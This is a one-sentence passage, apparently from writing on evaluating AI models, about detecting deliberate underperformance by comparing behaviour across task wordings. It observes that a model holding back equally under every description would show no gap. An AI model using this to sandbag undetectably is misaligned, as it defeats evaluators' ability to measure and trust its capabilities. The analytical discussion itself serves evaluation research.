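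To make such a comparison, someone has to guess which difference in wording might matter, and a model that held back equally under every description would show no gap.
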